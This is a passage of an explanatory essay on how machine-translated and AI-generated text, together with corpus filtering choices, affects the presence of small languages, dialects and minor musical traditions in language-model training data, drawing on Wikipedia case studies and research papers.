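The Copenhagen measurements give a rough idea of which version is realistic. Cutting a normal bell curve at 0.75 standard deviations lowers its Hill–Shannon diversity by about 64%, and cutting it at two standard deviations lowers it by about 15%. The typical model answering from memory was about 70% less varied than the search results, and GPT-5 was about 16% less varied. Peterson's standard assumption, the 0.75 cut, therefore fits the typical model in that test, while GPT-5 is close to the version with a cut at two, which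 had little effect. The comparison understates the models' loss of variety because it treats 40 web pages per topic as the whole of human knowledge.

A more basic limitation is that everyone in the simulation is looking for the same truth. A singer may value a local style because it belongs to the village, regardless of what it adds to public knowledge, and might keep singing it however easy the alternative became. On the other hand, the simulation rewards people for finding what others neglect, and few musicians can count on being paid for that.

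### How cheap tools could help minor forms

The same tools might also help rare forms. The music model in *SongSong* lets people hear thousand-year-old lyrics sung in something closer to a classical style, which the general services could not provide. The adapters for Hindustani music needed less than a day's worth of recordings. A small community could collect that much, though an 8% improvement may not satisfy its musicians.

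Some musicians already use AI according to their own priorities. *The Moving Drone* (2026) describes a project built around the first author's practice of Hindustani singing. The project prioritizes that tradition over the realism and sound quality that standard tests measure.

These are individual projects by specialists, and none of them shows how many people have taken up a minor form because of AI. In the experiment with Indian and American writers, both groups saved about a third of their time. If everyone works faster, a small genre can gain recordings and still lose share to pop. Even so, listeners and future models would have more of the genre to learn from, as long as the new recordings are faithful to it.

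## Small-language Wikipedias and machine-translated pages

Cheap machine-translation tools can help people who know a tradition well, but they also let others publish in languages they can't read. The best-documented cases come from Wikipedia, which has editions in more than 340 languages and records who created each article. For many small languages, Wikipedia is also one of the few sizeable sources of training text.

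### The Greenlandic Wikipedia

*How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (Jacob Judah, MIT Technology Review, September 2025) describes the Greenlandic Wikipedia, which started around 2003. It had about 1,500 articles when Kenneth Wehr, a German who had moved to Copenhagen to study Greenlandic, became its administrator around 2021. People who did not speak Greenlandic had written nearly all the articles, and a growing number of these contributors had pasted in machine translations. One article gave Canada's population as 41, and others contained meaningless strings of letters. Wehr deleted almost all of the articles.

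Wehr later asked Wikimedia, the organization behind Wikipedia, to close the edition. Its Language Committee agreed on September 12, 2025, and gave its reasons in a comment reposted as *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*. Greenlandic is an official language with about 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlanders had contributed to the edition in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible. The machine-made text came first from experimental Greenlandic translation software and later from tools such as Google Translate, and the edition had only one active administrator to remove it. The committee also noted a seemingly negative attitude towards the project in Greenland. It decided to move any remaining articles to the Incubator, where volunteers try out new editions.

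The closure of the Greenlandic Wikipedia removed very little good Greenlandic from the web, because so few speakers had written for the site. AI did not cause this shortage of writers, which began nearly twenty years before ChatGPT came out.

Judah's article also reports that volunteers who work on the Wikipedias of four African languages estimated that 40 to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. These figures are the volunteers' impressions, not counts from a random sample. The magazine audited the Wikipedia in Inuktitut, a relative of Greenlandic that Inuit in Canada speak, and estimated that more than two thirds of the pages longer than several sentences had machine-translated portions.

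The two estimates measure different things. The Inuktitut figure leaves out the shortest pages and counts any page with a machine-translated portion, even if a person wrote the rest. Neither figure measures the share of words that came from a machine, which would matter more for training a model.

### Scots, Cebuano and Egyptian Arabic

Small-language Wikipedias had similar problems before chatbots. In August 2020, it came out that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had created nearly 23,000 articles by hand, a large part of the Scots Wikipedia. They were mostly in English with respelled words. Volunteers deleted most of them, and the edition shrank from about 55,000 articles in 2018 to about 34,000 in late 2026.

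Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, has one of the largest Wikipedias, with 6.1 million articles. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that bots created about 99% of them. These bots are simple programs that insert facts from a database into ready-made sentences. The articles are often correct, but they repeat the same few sentences millions of times.

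Tatariya and colleagues ran every Wikipedia except the English one through filters that developers normally use on messy web text. The filters removed exact copies, near-copies and characters from the wrong script. Overall, they removed 29% of the articles and 12% of the characters. The Cebuano edition lost 80% of its articles as near-copies, and the Yorùbá edition lost almost 60% as exact copies, many of which contained only the word for "reference".

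Of the languages with the least data, 113 had editions in the best of four quality groups, which the team takes as a sign of dedicated moderators. That may be true of many, but the filters detect repetition and foreign scripts, not bad grammar. Nonsense articles in the Latin alphabet would pass if they differed from one another, so this audit might have missed much of what Wehr deleted.

The Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia used machine translation on a much larger scale. *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation* (Alshahrani, Haroon and colleagues, 2024) describes how a few users ran English templates through Google Translate and published more than a million articles without checking them. Two users created about 95% of the edition. By early 2024 it had 1.62 million articles, almost 400,000 more than the standard Arabic edition. The researchers' software discarded more than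 half of them because they had fewer than 50 words.

The researchers also measured how many words a text runs on average before repetition pushes its type–token ratio below a fixed level. The Egyptian edition, the largest of the three, had the most repetitive language, averaging 46 words, compared with 71 for standard Arabic and 90 for Moroccan Arabic, whose edition had fewer than 10,000 articles.

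Wikipedia classed all the Egyptian articles as human-made because the two users had ordinary accounts instead of registered bot accounts. A developer who removed only bot articles would have kept them all. At least one developer used the edition for training. *Nile-Chat* (2025), which presents language models for Egyptian Arabic, lists the September 2024 copy among its training data, with 1.6 million pages and about 80 million words. The Egyptian part of a filtered web crawl supplied far more text, at 439 million words.

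### Machine translation on the wider web

Translated pages are also common outside Wikipedia. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, looked for them without an AI detector. They started with a public collection of sentence pairs from 32 web crawls dating from December 2017 to February 2020. Other researchers had built the collection with software that matched sentences in different languages by comparing their embeddings. Thompson and colleagues joined pairs that shared a sentence, so that, for example, an English–Spanish pair and an English–Portuguese pair with the same English sentence became a group of three.

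The result was 6.4 billion different sentences in 90 languages, all with at least one translation. Of these, 57.1% belonged to groups of three or more languages. That is not a share of the whole web, since only 9.4% of English sentences and 17.5% of French ones had any translation.

Languages with less text online tended to be in larger groups of translations. The average size was 4.0 for the ten languages with the most data and 8.6 for the ten with the least. The pages the team found included tips for new boat owners and advice on deciding to be happy, which few people would pay to have translated by humans into eight or more languages. Estimated translation quality fell from 74.5 points for sentences in two languages to 68.3 for sentences in eight or more. Thompson and colleagues conclude that most of the large groups came from machine translation, probably done to earn advertising money.

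Linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences by topic. Conversation and opinion made up 22.5% of the sentences with one translation, but 40.1% of those in eight or more languages. Sentences that appeared in many languages were also shorter and more predictable. A small language therefore receives poorer than average English web content, and the translations are also below average.

The evidence is weaker for the smallest languages than the title suggests. The team could work out for only 54 languages what share of all sentences had a translation, and those did not include the 36 languages with the least data. It tested translation quality only between English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese. The matching software is also biased toward machine translations over human ones, which would make machine translation look more common than it is. However, the builders of another web collection told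 the team that filtering out the output of common translation plug-ins removed most of their sentence pairs in small languages.

These crawls are now nearly seven years old, and the study covered only languages that already had machine translation. More languages have it now; Google alone announced 110 additions to its translator in June 2024. None of the 2026 counts of AI text updates the estimate for machine translation.

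### Contamination and disappearance

Machine translation can make a small language more common in the training data while the text gets worse. In the standard account of model collapse, by contrast, a rare item becomes rarer until it disappears. Suppose a language has 10,000 human-written pages in a corpus of 100 million, and a website operator adds 40,000 machine-translated ones. The language's share rises from 0.01% to 0.05%. Someone who counts pages per language would see a fivefold improvement, even though four in five of the language's pages are now machine translations.

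Keeping the old data protects less against machine-translated pages than against disappearance. English pages hardly affect what a model learns about a small language, but machine-translated pages are in that language, so they directly affect which words the model learns to put together. Although all 10,000 human pages are still in the corpus, the model will learn these patterns mostly from the translations.

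Contamination can then cause the loss of rare content within the language. Translated pages about boats and happiness contain few words for local plants, kinship or ceremonies, and a machine translator that doesn't know a local idiom will use a literal version of the English one instead. The language's most distinctive expressions therefore become rarer in the training data, even as the language's overall share grows.

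The errors may also spread through the tools that sort web text by language. Tatariya and colleagues note that one widely used program for this was trained on Wikipedia. If the Wikipedia text is bad, such a program may accept more pages with the same faults and reject good ones. This is plausible, but the audit did not test it.

Judah's "doom spiral" is a loop of this kind. Machine translation systems are trained on a bad Wikipedia, people use them to write more articles, and the next systems are trained on those articles. Most of these steps are well documented individually, but it is much harder to show that the bad pages, and not just a shortage of good ones, make a model bad at a language.

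Ali Mehdi of Heritage Lab, a company in northern Quebec that makes tools for Indigenous languages, says that ChatGPT answers Inuktitut questions in gibberish (Baker, 2026, *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say*). Mehdi blames companies for taking Inuit data without consulting the communities. The gibberish could come from machine-translated pages, but a model trained on very little Inuktitut might also produce it, even if that text were perfect.

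### Have such pages made models worse?

Tatariya and colleagues ran the most direct tests. They trained two small models for each of 50 languages, one on the raw Wikipedia and one on the filtered version, then had both sort sentences by topic. For most languages the scores differed by less than five points out of 100, so the models had learned almost nothing from the removed articles. Removing the same number of articles at random did more harm, which confirms that the filters mostly picked out poor material.

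The Cebuano model improved by about 12 points after filtering, even though only a fifth of the articles remained. In this case, then, the bot text had hurt the model's performance.

Filtering had the opposite effect for Acehnese, a language of Indonesia. Its Wikipedia had only 13,000 articles, and filtering removed more than half of them. The model trained on the remaining articles scored 12 points lower than one trained on the full set. Even repetitive text can apparently be better than nothing when a language has so little text. But when the team started with a large model that already knew many other languages and trained it further on Acehnese, filtering raised the score by 8 points. Whether bad text hurts a model therefore depends on how much the model can learn from other text.

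An earlier paper by Alshahrani and other colleagues, *Performance Implications of Using Unrepresentative Corpora in Arabic Natural Language Processing* (2023), used two new tests about Arab states and found that models trained on automatically produced articles did worse than models trained on ones written by people. It also concluded that a corpus must be both large and written by people.

Some developers deliberately train models on machine translations, and there is good evidence that this can work. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) describes how one team selected high-quality English web pages, translated them sentence by sentence, and trained a new model on a corpus in ten languages. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) cites studies of Arabic, Indian languages and multilingual models in which training on translated text worked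 about as well as training on native text.

These results are compatible with the harm from Wikipedia bots, because the developers chose good English text and languages that their translation software could handle. The people who filled the Greenlandic Wikipedia used poor translation software and couldn't check its output. Machine translation therefore need not damage a model, but the machine-translated web text available in small languages tends to be the worst kind.

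Neither set of results provides much evidence about idiom. The models in the Wikipedia experiments classify text or fill in missing words, and a model can recognize that a sentence is about sport even if the grammar is wrong. Researchers would have to train one text generator with the translated pages and one without, then ask fluent speakers whether the pages make the writing sound foreign. There is good evidence that repetitive bot articles harm models, but until someone runs this test, harm from machine-translated nonsense is only plausible.

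### Would small languages reach a high synthetic share sooner?

Jarvis and colleagues argue that contamination will hit small communities first. How much people write themselves depends on resources such as education, free time and internet access. Generated text costs almost nothing, so its amount may depend more on population. If so, a poor community would have a larger share of synthetic text than a rich one of the same size.

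Suppose two languages have ten million speakers each. Speakers of the first write ten million pages a year by hand, and speakers of the second write 100,000. If each group also generates five million pages a year with AI, AI text makes up 33% of the new pages in the first language and 98% in the second. By the formula for a constant supply of fresh human text, an expression that models use half as often as people do would keep about 80% of its original share in the first language and 4% in the second.

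The argument depends on people being able to generate text in their own language, which most communities can't do. Stanford HAI's *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?* counts over 6,000 of the world's more than 7,000 living languages as unsupported across mainstream devices and software. Speakers of a language with no keyboard are unlikely to publish much generated text in it. The languages most at risk from this mechanism are probably those that have machine translation but few writers.

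In the Wikipedia cases, the amount of synthetic text had little to do with the number of speakers. Two people produced nearly all of the Egyptian edition, outsiders wrote the Greenlandic one, and most of the pages that Thompson and colleagues found probably came from website owners looking for advertising income. The premise about population is doubtful, so the conclusion may instead hold because even a little outside text can outweigh a small amount of human text.

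Non-English pages on the web as a whole have a lower AI share, but large languages dominate that average, so it does not refute the conclusion. Jarvis and colleagues also consider the possibility that every language has the same synthetic share. In that case, they think high-resource languages might even be harmed more at first, because the damage grows with the size of the corpus.

Jarvis and colleagues also argue that a community whose language makes up a shrinking share of the data, because other languages keep adding text, might generate text just to stay visible. Doing so would contaminate its own record. Human text is the obvious alternative, but it is expensive. They cite an estimate that if developers paid the people who wrote their training data, the data would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training itself.

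The available cases don't support this prediction well. The committee that closed the Greenlandic Wikipedia saw hostility to the project in Greenland, not a wish for more text. In Canada, the developers Baker interviewed want Inuit communities to own their language tools, and Heritage Lab built its Inuktitut translator with community members. The people who valued large numbers of pages were mostly editors with no ties to the language.

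A community would also gain little from the extra pages if they were bad. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of how well language models translate, found that quality generally rises with a language's share of web text. Maltese was the clearest exception, scoring about 0.74 despite having one of the smallest shares in the test. The paper attributes this to the carefully made translations and steady institutional support that Maltese has as an official language of the European Union. Models can therefore translate a language well even if its share of web text is small, but few small languages have a comparable institution supporting them.

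### Politics and the supply of good text

A community's language can also disappear for reasons unrelated to training data. Roche, in *Four villages in Tibet have a lot to tell us about AI*, describes Manegacha, which around 8,000 Tibetans speak. The Chinese state provides no schools, books, broadcasts or street signs in it, and its speakers face discrimination both as Tibetans and, from other Tibetans, as a linguistic minority. They can't organize politically to change this. Roche mainly argues against technology companies that promise to save endangered languages, and expects AI to make hardly any difference to most of these languages.

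The same reasoning counts against blaming AI for the decline of small languages. If parents stop speaking a language to their children because it keeps them out of jobs, the quality of its Wikipedia does not affect their decision. The timing in Canada fits this view. In a Statistics Canada survey that Baker cites, younger Inuit were less likely to speak Inuktitut very well in 2022 than in 2017, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that period.

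But Roche's argument works best for languages like Manegacha, which have almost no presence online. Bad text could matter more where a language has many learners and few fluent speakers, because the learners can't tell which pages are wrong. Robin Anawak, a researcher in Iqaluit who is building an Inuktitut translation tool, thinks AI could help many more people learn the language. If so, a tool that teaches bad Inuktitut could also do harm. The quality of the available text affects what young people learn, even if politics decides whether they learn a language at all.

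Advocates of Inari Saami, a language with a few hundred speakers in northern Finland, are more hopeful. They reason that if models learn from whatever is online, more good text should improve them. According to Judah, they treat their Wikipedia as a store of such text, have fluent speakers check the articles, and care more about quality than quantity.

A few people can ruin a small Wikipedia edition, but a few people can also repair one, which would be impossible in the English edition. If an edition has 10,000 human-written pages and 40,000 machine-translated ones, deleting the translations raises the human share from 20% to 100%. Reaching even 50% by writing new pages would take another 30,000, so a small community gets much more from deleting bad pages than from adding good ones. But repair also needs fluent speakers with time to spare, which the Inari Saami edition has and the Greenlandic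 edition never had.

But deleting a page removes it only from the live site. Developers keep old copies of Wikipedia and old web crawls, which still contain the false Scots and any nonsensical Greenlandic text that was online at the time. Accumulating old data protects rare human work, but it can also preserve bad pages long after speakers of the language have removed them.

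## How rare material can be kept in training data

Text in old crawls, whether false Scots or good writing in a small language, can affect a new model only if a developer's software includes it in the corpus. Developers sort crawled pages by language, remove copies, discard pages that look bad and decide how often to repeat the rest. Any of these steps can remove rare material long before recursive training could.

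The companies behind the leading chatbots do not release their corpora or their exact filters. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes the origin of training data as often "complex, layered, and opaque". The best evidence on filtering therefore comes from open corpora. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) explain every step they took to turn 96 Common Crawl snapshots into 5 billion documents in languages other than English.

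### Sorting pages by language

The FineWeb2 team used GlotLID, a program that can label text in about 1,880 languages. Pages in a language without a label are either lost or put in another language's collection. Regional varieties usually have no label either. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) presents a separate corpus of 41 billion tokens for European Portuguese, because multilingual collections tend to mix such varieties.

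Language identification is less reliable on web pages than its usual test scores suggest. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label web text in 109 language varieties and tested eight programs on it. One program, GlotLID, had an average F1 score of 96.5 on clean, professionally translated sentences but 68.6 on the web text. An F1 score of 100 means a program finds all the text in a language and never applies the label wrongly. The two tests cover different sets of languages, which may explain part of the gap. But the web score may also be too high, because the researchers used existing programs, including GlotLID, to find pages for the speakers to label, so text that no program recognized could hardly enter the test.

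Even a tiny error rate in language identification can leave a small language's corpus mostly in other languages. In the largest combined test by Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, the language identifier GlotLID wrongly applied a language's label to an average of 0.006% of text in other languages. At that rate, if a crawl contained 10,000 pages in a small language and a billion in others, 60,000 of the others would get the small language's label, and 86% of the pages with that label would be in the wrong language. Penedo and colleagues report that false matches sometimes make up more than 90% of such a corpus, especially if the language has a much larger relative.

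To remove the false matches, they listed words that are common in each small language but rare elsewhere, and discarded pages that contained none of them. This was too strict for some languages, such as English-based pidgins, so they kept rejected pages whose web address contained the language's name or code. CommonLID similarly exempted Scottish Gaelic, Irish, Nigerian Pidgin, Southern Sotho and Shona from its filter for stray English because the filter made so many mistakes on them.

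FineWeb2 has 1,868 combinations of language and script, but 642 of them have 100 documents or fewer. In 70% of the combinations, most documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. This is partly because little else is online in many of these languages, and partly because programs that identify languages are often trained on Bible translations for small languages, so they recognize that kind of text best. A language can therefore be in a corpus without any of its speakers' songs, jokes or stories.

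### Removing copies

Removing duplicates mostly helps rare material, because it cuts widely copied pages more than unique ones. But it could harm traditions with many similar versions of the same text, such as ballads. FineWeb2's software compares the sets of five-word sequences on two pages. With its settings, pages that share three quarters of their combined sequences have a 77% chance of being treated as copies, and pages that share half have a 5% chance.

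Changing one word alters up to five of the five-word sequences in a text, so two versions of a ballad that differ in every tenth word have only about a third of their sequences in common. The software would almost never merge them. It would often merge versions that differ by only a few words in the whole song, though those differences may matter to a folklorist.

Penedo and colleagues then repeated some of the remaining pages up to ten times, which they call *rehydration*. They used the number of copies of a page on the web as a clue to its quality. In French and most other languages they checked, their filters rejected pages that occurred only once, or very many times, more often than pages with a moderate number of copies. They gave the groups with high rejection rates a weight of 1 and the group with the lowest rate a weight of 10. This improved the models' test scores, but a song transcribed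 on only one website would usually get the lowest weight.

### Quality filters and dialects

Developers often use Wikipedia as the standard for a quality filter. *Reflections and New Directions* points out that a filter that prefers text resembling Wikipedia will mainly keep Standard American English, written in the third person in a neutral, fairly formal style. It also cites a 2022 study by Suchin Gururangan and colleagues, in which filters trained on Wikipedia and a collection of linked web pages favored text from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

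For small languages, Wikipedia can be a bad standard even for grammar and vocabulary. FineWeb2's filters require each page to contain at least two of a language's most common words. Some Wikipedias contained so much English that many words on the first lists of common words were English, and the team had to correct the lists.

The clearest measurements of how filters affect a dialect concern African American Language (AAL), the rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use. In *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues used a classifier to search for AAL in 12 mostly English corpora. One was the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), which was filtered using a list of "bad words". Jesse Dodge and colleagues had found in 2021 that this list disproportionately removed AAL.

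Newer counts show the same pattern. Without the word list, C4 has about 395 million documents, of which the classifier labels 447,032 as AAL. With the list, it has about 365 million, including 280,604 labeled AAL. The list therefore removed 37% of the AAL documents and less than 8% of all documents. It also changed which features were common in the remaining AAL text. Sentences without a form of "to be", such as "he running", were the most frequently detected AAL feature before filtering and much less prominent afterwards.

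African American Language (AAL) made up about 0.03% of a sample from FineWeb, an English web corpus, but 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, a selection of its most educational pages. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automatic filters, and most were more likely to keep mainstream white English than AAL, particularly in song lyrics and social media posts.

These counts are rough, because the classifier often mistakes other things for AAL. Three native speakers checked a sample of the C4 documents. They found features of AAL in 45% of the texts that the classifier rated 50 to 60% likely to be AAL, but in only 23% of those it rated above 90%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Some of the convincing imitations came from companies' social media accounts. A developer who added more pages with high AAL scores might therefore add very little of the dialect as people speak it.

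Learned filters can also pick up features unrelated to quality. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found one that judged documents partly by their length. Such a filter could reject proverbs and song lyrics just because their lengths are unusual for web pages. The same paper found that these filters improve models by removing bad pages, and that the pages they keep do not particularly resemble the high-quality examples. If so, a developer might get much of the benefit by discarding only the worst pages.

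An easy precaution is to keep the text that filters remove. Penedo and colleagues published their corpus both before and after quality filtering, so someone with a better filter for a particular language can apply it to the earlier version.

### What an AI detector does to a dialect's share

Developers may also want to use a detector to remove AI-generated pages. Jarvis and colleagues fear that detectors would remove unusual human language, and tests by Visokay and colleagues lend some support to this. In those tests, human-written pages that mixed English with another language were wrongly flagged about six times as often as purely English ones, so removing every flagged page would reduce the mixed pages' share of the human text by about a quarter.

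Suppose a detector of AI-generated text wrongly flags 1% of human-written pages in a standard language and 10% of those in a dialect. If a corpus has a million human-written pages, 1,000 of them in the dialect, removing the flagged pages cuts 9,990 standard-language pages and 100 dialect pages. The dialect's share of the human-written pages falls from 0.1% to 0.091%.

The result changes if the corpus also contains 500,000 AI-generated pages, all in the standard language, and the detector catches 80% of them:

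| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human pages, standard language | 999,000 | 989,010 |
| Human pages, dialect | 1,000 | 900 |
| AI-generated pages | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Dialect's share of all pages | 0.067% | 0.083% |

The detector still removes 100 of the dialect's pages, but the dialect's share rises by nearly a quarter because the detector removes far more AI pages. With these error rates, the share rises whenever more than about 11% of the other pages are AI-generated. At the AI shares measured on the web in 2026, a biased detector could therefore increase a dialect's share relative to the standard language, though it would remove some of the dialect's few human pages.

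Whether that is a good trade depends on which 100 pages are removed. If the detector flags the most distinctive writing, as the C4 word list seems to have done, the remaining 900 pages will be closer to the standard language. Losses also add up across filters, so five filters that each removed a random tenth of the dialect pages they received would leave only 59% of the original dialect pages. A developer could reduce these losses by measuring each filter's errors separately for each dialect and having a speaker check the rejected pages, though this would be expensive for more than a few dialects.

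### Text from before chatbots

Pages collected before ChatGPT's release can't contain its output, so they don't need to be checked for it. FineWeb2 draws on Common Crawl snapshots from summer 2013 to April 2024, and most of that period predates ChatGPT. Common Crawl's archive is free, so the main cost is reprocessing it.

Old crawls contain machine translation and bot-written Wikipedia articles, and they lack anything that was never online. Printed books can fill some of these gaps. In July 2026, the Chinese technology site 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* ("AI companies are buying up old books in bulk") reported orders of between 1,000 and a million books, and said that booksellers' sales had risen fivefold within months. Buying books in bulk probably helps languages with a large publishing industry more than those with a mainly oral tradition. It would not help preserve the eshuva, for example, unless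 somebody had written the songs down.

An archive also stops at a certain date. A model trained only on text up to 2022 would miss the words that speakers of a living dialect have invented since then.

### Labels and marks

If AI companies marked their output, developers could remove it without judging anyone's style. Such a filter would keep a dialect writer's unmarked text. Labels would also let developers weight human and synthetic data differently, and He and colleagues name watermarks as one way to tell the two apart.

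Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form. China's labeling rules for AI-generated content, which took effect in September 2025, require both visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata.

These marks may be lost before the text reaches a training corpus. FineWeb2's software extracts the text from a page's code, so a label stored elsewhere in the page would be lost unless the developer recorded it separately. Metadata is also lost when someone copies a paragraph into a new document. A *watermark*, a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, can survive copying, but developers have not widely adopted them.

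Deezer uses its own detector to label AI-generated music, without waiting for AI companies or uploaders to label it. The detector recognizes the output of generators such as Suno and Udio, and Deezer has labeled over 14 million albums since June 2025, according to Wendel. Deezer also keeps detected tracks out of its recommendations and plans to add a switch before the end of 2026 that removes AI-generated tracks, albums and the related artists from a user's search results.

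The labels matter more than the exclusion for training data, because a company with access to the catalogue could use them to leave AI tracks out. The exclusion mainly affects the social loop, because listeners come across fewer imitations and may have more time for human musicians. A mistake does more harm to a small tradition. If the detector mistook a seperewa player's unusual tuning for a sign of AI, people using the switch could no longer find that player, and the tradition might have only a few others on the service.

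### Repeating rare material

Developers can also raise a style's share by repeating examples of it, which is called *oversampling*. If the 1,000 dialect pages in a million appear ten times each, the dialect's share rises from 0.1% to about 1%. Repetition helped Llama 3.1 learn an unusual metaphor in the experiment by Fortier and colleagues.

Repetition does not add new words, tunes or speakers, though. The ten copies also repeat every mistake on the original pages, so oversampling a collection of machine translations would make matters worse. Models are also more likely to memorize repeated text, and *Fine PT-PT Web* mentions less memorization as a benefit of removing duplicates. Jarvis and colleagues cite an analysis by Farnadi and colleagues, according to which models already tend to memorize data about under-represented groups more than other data. Repeating a small community's texts ten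 times would increase the risk that a model reproduces someone's private stories word for word.

### Changing how models learn from synthetic text

Companies also train on synthetic data deliberately, for example to avoid paying people to write answers. They could continue to do so but change the training procedure so that it narrows the model less. *ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such change. The study later appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* and received some press coverage, including *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026).

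In ordinary training, each token adds a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. A token with a probability of 95% adds only 0.05, while one with a probability of 1% adds 4.6. *Truncated cross-entropy* sets the penalty to zero whenever the probability is above a limit, usually 90%, so the model learns only from tokens it predicted less confidently. The method is based on the idea that models are especially confident about text they generated, so it should reduce the influence of synthetic text without anyone having to identify it.

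The researchers explain the effect with a bell curve. If biased sampling reduces the variance by 10% in each generation, the model can offset the loss by ignoring roughly the middle tenth of the samples, according to their formula. If it ignores too many, the variance can grow without limit.

The researchers tested the method on Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models with about a billion parameters. At each of six stages, the latest model rewrote all the earlier training text, and the researchers added the same amount of new human text. By the last stage, about a sixth of the data was human-written. They measured how often each model chose the true continuation of a passage from the original text over a false one. Random guessing would score 50%.

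On the oldest portion, which the models had rewritten most often, scores with ordinary training fell below 75% between the first and second rewriting. With truncated cross-entropy, they fell below 75% after about three rewritings. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues summarize this as 2.3 times more synthetic data before collapse, although they give 1.7 in their conclusion. Across all portions of the Wikipedia text, the difference at the last stage was modest. Llama answered 71.4% of questions correctly with truncated cross-entropy, compared with 69.2% with ordinary training.

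None of these tests counted rare words, dialects or styles. The method could plausibly help preserve them, because a model assigns low probability to most words in an unfamiliar dialect and would keep learning from those words, but it would also keep learning from typing errors. The method can't bring back a phrase that has already disappeared from the data.

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, tested the same rule in a different setting. They had Qwen3-1.7B, a small Chinese model, answer 3,000 questions, trained it on its own answers, and repeated this for five rounds. They tracked the entropy of the answers, which falls as the model becomes more certain of each next word. These are the results after four rounds, calculated from their average rates:

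| Training method | Entropy compared with the start |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, each answer used twice | 40% |
| Truncated cross-entropy | 48% |
| Each answer used once | 79% |
| Half the answers replaced with human-written ones | about 300% |

Using each answer only once worked much better than the special penalty and took fewer resources. The remaining loss came from the sampling settings, which excluded unlikely words. When Sumit and colleagues stopped excluding those words and used each answer once, the entropy stayed flat, though they tested this in only one run. They had predicted this result because a model trained on exact samples of its own output doesn't shift in any particular direction on average. Random drift would still remove rare answers, and entropy doesn't show which answers survive.

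The human answers had by far the largest effect, but they made the model less confident than its accuracy justified, so more entropy is not always better.

### New material and who controls it

People can keep a tradition's recent work in the data only if somebody records it. To make CommonLID, more than eighty volunteers, mostly language technology researchers, labeled web pages in their own languages, many of them at online events. Anyone who labeled at least 100 documents could become an author of the paper, and ten people labeled over 1,000. But some participants had hardly anything to label, because the existing programs had found so few pages in their languages. Those communities would have to write or record new material first.

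This is expensive, and synthetic text can waste part of the investment. Jarvis and colleagues work through an example based on the theory of Dohmatob and colleagues. Reducing a model's error tenfold takes ten times as many examples if the data are purely human, but a hundred times as many if 10% are synthetic. The example is pessimistic because it assumes a permanent mismatch between the two kinds of data. Still, it suggests that a community with little money should keep its own collection free of generated text, or at least label that text clearly.

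Communities may also prefer to keep their material out of training data. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues note that owners are increasingly withdrawing permission to use their data, especially for high-quality sources. Researchers may no longer use JW300, a multilingual collection that was once available to them. Privacy law can have a similar effect, since a person may ask a company to delete data it would need to keep for accumulation to work. If singers withhold their recordings, models may never learn the style, but the tradition loses nothing they wanted to share.

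Asking a community for consent assumes that someone can speak for it. When Deas and colleagues asked their three native speakers which AAL texts a language model should be allowed to produce, the speakers agreed only slightly more often than chance. They agreed no more often than chance on which texts were stereotypes. A developer who consulted only one of the three would have ended up with a noticeably different corpus depending on which one they chose.
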